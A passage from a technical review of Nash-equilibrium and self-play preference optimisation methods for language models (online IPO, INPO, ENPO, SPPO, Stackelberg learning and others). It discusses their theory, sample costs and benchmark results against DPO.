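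Nobody can search all policies for the most uncertain opponent, so in the experiments the enhancer generates four responses with the main agent and keeps the one that wins a small tournament. This selects good responses instead of uncertain ones, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Ye and colleagues approximate the equilibrium with an online form of IPO. They divide the log-probabilities by response length because IPO usually failed to converge without this.

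They started from a 7-billion-parameter model and ran three rounds, with an 8-billion-parameter preference model in place of human judges:

| Policy | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12% | 4.6% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.3% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.4% |
| Online algorithm | 78% | 17.7% |

The middle column comes from the same judge that labelled the training data. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval, however, and the online algorithm did nearly twice as well there too. This is good evidence for collecting new comparisons but not for general preferences, because Ye and colleagues didn't include a reward-based method that also collected new comparisons.

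### When self-play never finds the best response

Simpler self-play methods explore only by sampling responses from the current policy. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of exploration in INPO, a method that updates the policy directly from comparisons without fitting a preference model. It proves that, in the worst case, the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β, where β is the weight of the KL penalty.

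The problem arises when the reference policy almost never produces a very good response. If β = 0.01 and one response has a win rate of 100% while another has 50%, the first response's probability relative to the second's is e⁵⁰ times higher at equilibrium than under the reference policy. So the equilibrium policy may produce a response almost every time even if the reference policy produces it only once in e²⁵, or 72 billion, attempts. Self-play can't reward a response that it has never sampled. Nan and colleagues point out that the same thing can happen to online DPO when Bradley-Terry holds, so general preferences aren't the cause.

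Their algorithm, ENPO, adds an explorer that serves much the same purpose as Ye and colleagues' enhancer, and a term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. It removes the exponential growth without fitting a preference model or solving a game exactly. However, round t requires roughly t³ comparisons, so 100 rounds require about 26 million. A second version, BENPO, does fit a preference model and solve games. Its total shortfall over T rounds grows in proportion to ln T, so halving the average shortfall takes a little over twice as many rounds, rather than the four times as many needed under a √T bound.

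The worst case may be rare. In the experiments, β was at most 0.0025, and under the theorem INPO could still fail at that value after 10⁴⁰ samples. Yet INPO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 34.8% to 53.7%. With the same default step size, a practical version of ENPO reached only 52.0%. With larger steps, ENPO did better, reaching 58.3% at a setting where INPO fell to 30.2%. The training labels contained no cycles because they came from a reward model that gives each response a single score, so the gain must come from exploration or stability.

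### Preferences that are wrong or that change

Estimated preferences can be wrong even after careful exploration, and the people who use a model may differ from those who labelled its training data. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, look for a policy that does well even if the true preferences differ somewhat from the estimates. They consider every table of preference probabilities within a chosen distance ρ of the estimated table, and choose the policy with the highest payoff under the worst combination of opponent and table.

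The distance is the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities, summed over all pairs. Reducing a 51% majority to a tie uses 0.0002 of the permitted distance, while reducing a 70% majority to a tie uses 0.087. The method therefore gives little weight to narrow majorities, which may be due to chance.

This resembles Ye and colleagues' pessimistic algorithm, except that their set of candidates narrows as data accumulate. Ahmed and colleagues let developers choose ρ, so the set can also allow for later changes in the population, which present data can't reveal. The result depends on ρ, and if ρ is large, the policy guards against preferences that people may not have.

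Solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable in general, because the opponent and the table have to be chosen together. Ahmed and colleagues replace it with a four-player game whose players control the policy, the opponent, the table, and the size of the penalty for moving the table further from the estimate. The players' average choices approach the equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T.

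Ahmed and colleagues tested their policy in small artificial games, where it had a better worst case than Nash-MD for every prompt. In a summarisation task, outside AI judges preferred it in five of six configurations. The researchers say that these experiments illustrate the method but don't verify its guarantees.

### What does generality cost in data?

Under the standard bounds, halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons for both reward models and general preferences. But if knowing about one response to a prompt tells us nothing about the others, learning general preferences requires estimating a separate probability for every pair of responses, while Bradley-Terry requires only one score per response.

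For a fixed dataset, the coverage coefficient C can be much larger with general preferences than with a Bradley-Terry model. Suppose the data compare random pairs from m equally common responses, and the best policy always writes the same response. With general preferences, C is m²/2, because only direct comparisons between two responses provide evidence about which of them wins. With a Bradley-Terry model and fairly even preferences, C is about m, because every comparison involving either response helps. For 1,000 responses, C is 500,000 with general preferences and about 1,000 with the Bradley-Terry model. The bound also contains ln N, which grows with the number of unknowns and widens the gap further.

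But finding an unbeaten policy doesn't require learning the whole table. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin) shows how to find one with existing reinforcement learning algorithms. Each of two players gets a separate copy of the task and can't see or affect the other's copy. At the end, a judge compares the two results, and the winner gets a reward of 1 and the loser 0. An equilibrium of this game gives a minimax winner for the original task.

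If the judge looks only at the final state, each player can run a standard algorithm designed for rewards that change unpredictably. For a task with S states, A actions and H steps, the number of comparisons needed is at most about

S²AH³/ε²,

leaving out logarithms. Choosing among m responses to one prompt is a task with one state, one step and m actions, so it takes about m/ε² comparisons. This is the same order as the number needed to find the best of m options when each has a score. In this simple case, generality costs almost nothing as long as judges can answer questions throughout training.

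A score's main advantage is that developers can reuse it. Wang and colleagues also describe an interface between a reinforcement learning algorithm and human judges for when scores exist. It keeps a set of plausible reward functions. When the algorithm needs the reward for a new attempt, the interface returns one immediately if all the functions give roughly the same value. Otherwise, judges compare the attempt with a fixed one, and the interface discards the functions that don't fit their answers. The number of comparisons depends on how complicated the reward function is and on the accuracy needed, but doesn't increase with the number of attempts the algorithm makes. In their method for general preferences, by contrast, every attempt needs a new comparison.

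The interface requires developers to know the curve that turns score differences into choice probabilities, and the curve must not be too flat. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can't always be identified without these conditions. Their method for general preferences doesn't need them.

Neither method would be practical with a separate entry for every text, because S would have to include every possible beginning of a response. Real preference models use features that many texts share. The 8-billion-parameter Llama models summarise a text in 4,096 numbers. If these features were fixed and only the output layer were trained, a reward model would have 4,096 weights to learn, a six-dimensional GPM would have 24,576, and a model that allows any skew-symmetric product of the features would have about 8.4 million. Allowing a few kinds of cycle therefore adds far fewer weights than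 allowing all of them.

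## Do equilibrium methods train better language models?

Self-play updates depend on each response's win rate against the current policy. Measuring one win rate takes many comparisons, and turning win rates into new probabilities requires a sum over every possible response. Practical methods avoid that sum by using losses calculated from a sample of responses, and some also avoid measuring win rates.

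### IPO with fresh responses

IPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Its loss pulls h(winner, loser), the policy's shift towards the winner, to 1/(2β). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* keeps this loss but samples both responses in every pair from the current policy. A learned preference model then compares them. Each gradient step treats the sampled responses as fixed data.

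The opponent is now the policy itself instead of whatever produced the data, so the method now aims for the equilibrium with a KL penalty, the only point where the average gradient is zero. The paper also proves that online IPO moves the policy in the same average direction as self-play. Each comparison adjusts the probabilities of both responses, which can make the updates less noisy than in ordinary policy-gradient training.

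A variant, IPO-MD, draws both responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, as Nash-MD does for its opponent. It converges to a slightly different policy. If the mixture gives the reference policy a 12.5% share, mixing the final policy with the reference policy in the same proportion gives the equilibrium for a penalty 14% stronger than β. As in Nash-MD, practical versions only approximate the geometric mixture.

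### Deriving the INPO loss

Online IPO needs new responses for every gradient step. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) instead works in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy writes responses to many prompts, a judge compares them, and training minimises a loss on those comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, derive the loss in four steps:

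1. Start from the self-play rule with a KL penalty: π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z. Nobody knows Z or the win rates.
2. Divide the formula for y by the formula for another response y′, which removes Z, and take logarithms. Let h_t(y, y′) = ln[π(y)/π(y′)] − (1 − ηβ) ln[π_t(y)/π_t(y′)] − ηβ ln[π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)]. The new policy then satisfies h_t(y, y′) = η[P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t)] for every pair.
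3. The new policy is therefore the only one that minimises the average squared difference between the two sides, with y and y′ drawn independently from π_t.
4. Replace the unknown win rates with the label for the pair. As in IPO, this doesn't move the minimum, because both responses come from the same distribution.

The loss is then

average of [h_t(winner, loser) − η/2]².

Suppose the current policy is still the reference policy and writes A and B equally often, and judges prefer A to B 70% of the time. A's win rate against the policy is 60% and B's is 40%. With η = 5, step 2 requires ln[π(A)/π(B)] to be 5 × 0.2 = 1. The loss gives the same answer, because the target for this logarithm is 2.5 for 70% of the labels and −2.5 for the other 30%, which averages to 1. The new policy therefore writes A 73% of the time.

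INPO thus keeps each new policy close to both the current policy, which limits the change in each round, and the reference policy, which limits the total drift. If ηβ = 1, the current policy's term disappears and each round becomes ordinary IPO on fresh responses. The new policy is then the best response to the old one, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such greedy steps are unstable.

They prove that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks as 1/T, as for Nash-MD. But their language model experiments used three rounds and β ≈ 0.0017. For those values, the bound on the distance is above two million, while the starting distance can't exceed 300, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that training moved the models any closer to the equilibrium.

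The experiments also depart from step 3. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and a knockout tournament picked the best and the worst for training. This takes 11 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But the best and worst of eight aren't two random responses, so minimizing the loss no longer gives exactly π_{t+1}.

### Methods that estimate win rates

Two methods from 2024 use estimated win rates rather than single labels. Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), by Rosset and colleagues, calculates each response's win rate against the current policy, then fits the new policy by maximum likelihood. Accurate win rates are hard to get, so the practical version uses the DPO loss instead. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe it as an online version of DPO.

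SPPO, by Wu and colleagues, is easily confused with SPO, by Swamy and colleagues. SPPO's game has no KL penalty, and the method trains the policy towards the multiplicative-weights update. It estimates the win rates by using a pairwise preference model to compare the sampled responses with one another. With eight responses, each estimate would rest on comparisons with only the other seven.

### Early results against DPO

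In the 2024 test of online IPO, a model with 770 million parameters learned to summarise news articles. Online IPO, online DPO and Nash-MD all used the same preference model, and a larger model, PaLM 2, judged the summaries. Online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's 60.8% of the time and Nash-MD's 62.1%. IPO-MD did about as well as online IPO.

Online IPO also beat a reward-based baseline 79.1% of the time, but the comparison was uneven. The researchers chose the baseline's settings after 10,000 training steps, then chose each other method's settings and stopping point, within 30,000 steps, by how well it did against that baseline. Online DPO, which doesn't aim for an equilibrium, beat the same baseline 72.7% of the time, so most of the margin doesn't depend on aiming for one.

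Online IPO's lead over online DPO may not come from cycles either. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* proves that, unless judges are evenly split, the two methods have different goals even with only two responses, which can't form a cycle.

INPO's main test started from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues compared INPO with iterative DPO, which also collects new comparisons each round, so fresh samples can't explain the difference. They ran both methods with two judges, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise preference model:

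| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Bradley-Terry | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Bradley-Terry | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Pairwise | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Pairwise | 42.6% | 37.8% |

Arena-Hard has 500 technical questions, and GPT-4 Turbo judged both benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, INPO led DPO by 14.1 points with the pairwise judge and by 9.3 points with the Bradley-Terry judge. The Bradley-Terry judge can't represent cycles, so about two thirds of INPO's lead remains without them.

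Zhang and colleagues attribute the better results with the pairwise judge to the fact that it doesn't assume a Bradley-Terry model. If INPO gained by handling cycles that DPO can't, switching to the pairwise judge should have helped INPO more than DPO. It did on AlpacaEval, where INPO gained 5.0 points and DPO 0.2, but on Arena-Hard DPO gained 5.4 points and INPO 3.1. Sampling error could explain much of these differences. Pairwise judges can also be more accurate for reasons unrelated to cycles, as the reasoning results in the previous section suggest.

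Tuning may explain part of INPO's lead over DPO. Zhang and colleagues tried five step sizes for INPO and used published implementations of DPO and SPPO. When they started from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained on human feedback, INPO's lead shrank to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval and 5.4 on Arena-Hard. On six tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, INPO's average was 1.2 points above DPO's with the first starting model and 0.7 points with the second.

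These scores are now out of date, and AlpacaEval was a narrow measure even at the time. The small INPO model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval (42.6% to 40.5%) but much lower on Arena-Hard (37.8% to 60.4%).

### Newer tests of stabilised self-play

Zhou and colleagues tested EGPO, the method that looks one step ahead, on safety prompts with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They kept the two best checkpoints from each method. EGPO's checkpoints beat the reference policy about 77% of the time, compared with about 72% for plain self-play and 73% for Nash-MD. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat plain self-play 56% to 58% of the time and another equilibrium method, magnetic preference optimisation (MPO), 51% to 53% of the time.

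The same model supplied the training comparisons and judged the results, so EGPO may partly have learned that model's quirks. Zhou and colleagues didn't test DPO or a reward-based method. Their results are evidence that looking ahead improves equilibrium training, but not that equilibrium training is better than the alternatives.

They report that their judge's preferences are non-transitive. MPO beat the reference policy slightly less often than Nash-MD did, yet beat Nash-MD in direct comparisons. But all three majorities fit a transitive ranking, with MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy third. The results violate at most strong stochastic transitivity, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

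Tiapkin and colleagues provide a better comparison with DPO. They trained a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, using a small pairwise judge, and evaluated it with a separate judge with 27 billion parameters. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the method in each column:

| | Online DPO | Online IPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash Prox | 53.4% | 56.3% | 94.3% |
| Online DPO | – | 52.8% | 93.3% |
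| Online IPO | 47.2% | – | 93.6% |

The margins of error are at most 1.7 points at the 99.9% confidence level. Online DPO beat online IPO, reversing the 2024 result, but the three methods shared nearly all of the improvement over the starting model. Nash Prox differs from online IPO mainly in its second anchor. Online DPO could use such an anchor too, but Tiapkin and colleagues didn't include that version. They also left out Nash-MD and EGPO because each configuration would have taken around 1,000 GPU hours.

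In the artificial game, whose preferences didn't fit Bradley-Terry, online DPO moved away from the equilibrium during training. If the judge's preferences in the language experiment had been equally intransitive, we might have expected a larger gap between DPO and Nash Prox. This is only indirect evidence, since the two experiments differ in many other ways.

### One policy answers and another refines

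In the games so far, neither player sees the other's response before writing its own. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let one player go second. A *leader* writes a response y, and a *follower* reads it and writes y′, trying to produce something that judges prefer. Training therefore looks for

max over leaders, min over followers, of the average P(y ≻ y′),

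with a KL penalty for each player.

Without penalties, the leader never needs to randomise. It chooses the response that loses by the least to its strongest opponent. In the cycle where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%, the leader chooses B or C, because each loses at most 70% of the time. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Unlike the minimax winner, the leader's choice is a single response, but 70% of judges would prefer the follower's.

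Pásztor and colleagues argue that the follower helps people who can ask for another answer. Suppose three equal groups have the circular rankings of the Condorcet paradox, and a user wants their favourite response. Independent draws from the even mixture produce it within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70%. A leader and follower produce it within two tries 67% of the time and always within three, because each refinement moves one step round the cycle. However, a model that never repeated itself would do equally well.

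One language model can play both roles. As the follower, it sees the leader's response and an instruction to improve it. Pásztor and colleagues trained a model with half a billion parameters this way. They used the same preference model, learned from human ratings, for both training and evaluation. The leader tied with a Nash-MD model, and each beat a reward-based model about 61% of the time. The follower beat the Nash-MD model 59.4% of the time and the leader 60.5% of the time.

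The follower also improved other models' responses. Judges preferred its revision to the original 60.0% of the time for Nash-MD's responses and 66.5% of the time for the reward-based model's. When asked to improve their own responses, the Nash-MD model barely changed their quality and the reward-based model made them worse. This is good evidence that training a model to revise helps it revise. But developers can also train a model to revise using a reward model, and the experiment didn't include a model trained that way, so the result isn't evidence that the game itself helps. The follower also has the advantage of a second attempt.

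A larger test used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions that a program can check:

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval, unadjusted | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.8% | 14.3% | 67.5% |
| DPO | 33.4% | 40.2% | 75.2% |
| Leader | 35.0% | 25.6% | 71.7% |
| Follower | 44.6% | 34.5% | 61.9% |

The follower scored higher than the DPO model with the length adjustment but lower without it, and was much worse at following instructions. The training data also differed, since the DPO model learned from stronger models' responses and feedback, while the leader and follower learned from their own responses and a 70-billion-parameter judge.

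### Image models trained on transitive comparisons

In *Towards General Preference Alignment*, Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026) extend INPO to diffusion models, which create an image by removing noise step by step. The probability of a finished image is hard to calculate, so they estimate the terms in h_t from how accurately each model predicts the noise. They also replace the squared loss with −ln σ(β h_t(winner, loser)), the kind of loss DPO uses. Here β scales the loss and isn't the KL penalty weight.

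For each prompt, the current model made eight images. Five automatic scoring models ranked them, and training used the images with the best and worst average ranks. An average rank is a single number for each image, so the comparisons within a batch can't form a cycle. Even so, the method beat online DPO on all three sets of prompts for both image models. Its average win rate over the original model was 1.5 to 5.0 points higher than online DPO's. The same five scoring models judged the results, so this doesn't show that people would prefer the images.

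An ablation suggests that the anchor caused the gain. When the reference policy is the only anchor, the method reduces to online DPO. Hu and colleagues found that weighting the reference policy and the previous policy equally worked best overall, raising one of the five scores, ImageReward, from 0.69 to 0.89. The comparisons came from the same source throughout, so the ability to represent cycles can't explain this gain.

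A moving anchor may also explain part of INPO's lead over DPO in language models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the reference policy from INPO's anchor, leaving only the previous policy, the AlpacaEval score with the pairwise judge fell from 42.6% to 41.6%, still far above iterative DPO's 28.5%.

Hu and colleagues also tested INPO's squared loss, which did substantially worse than their logistic loss. On one score, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. They point out that the squared loss assumes random pairs with probabilistic labels, whereas they always trained on the best and worst of eight images. But the minimum of the logistic loss isn't the INPO update, so their more successful version no longer optimizes exactly for the equilibrium.

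### What an average win rate leaves out

A policy can have a good average win rate and still fail badly for some prompts or people. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) criticises both reward-based and equilibrium training for this. Suppose response A wins 60% of comparisons against everything the opponent writes, while B wins 90% against half of the opponent's responses and 30% against the other half. Both average 60%, so equilibrium training treats them as equally good.

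Their alternative replaces the average with a *risk measure*, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. For example, if only the worst half of the match-ups are averaged, A scores 60% and B scores 30%. Horwitz and colleagues prove that self-play with a single policy still works for a broad class of these measures. They report safer policies with no significant loss in win rate. Using a risk measure changes what counts as a good response, and would matter even if preferences were perfectly transitive.

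### What would isolate the effect of cycles?

A direct test could start by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to one pairwise judge's verdicts. Researchers would then train one policy on the original verdicts and another on the verdicts implied by the scores, using the same algorithm, prompts and number of comparisons. They would also need to measure how often the original verdicts form cycles, because the test can't show whether handling cycles helps if there are almost none.

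None of the language model experiments above does this. INPO's two judges differ both in accuracy and in whether they can express cycles. The GPM experiments in the previous section come closer, because both kinds of judge process one response at a time. Those experiments showed no clear benefit from representing cycles.

The tests also provide little evidence about the largest models, because none of the teams trained a language model with more than 8 billion parameters. The online IPO paper leaves a conversational model with more than 100 billion parameters to future work. Researchers at Google DeepMind developed online IPO, and a team that included Tencent researchers developed INPO, but that isn't evidence that a leading laboratory uses equilibrium training for the models it releases.
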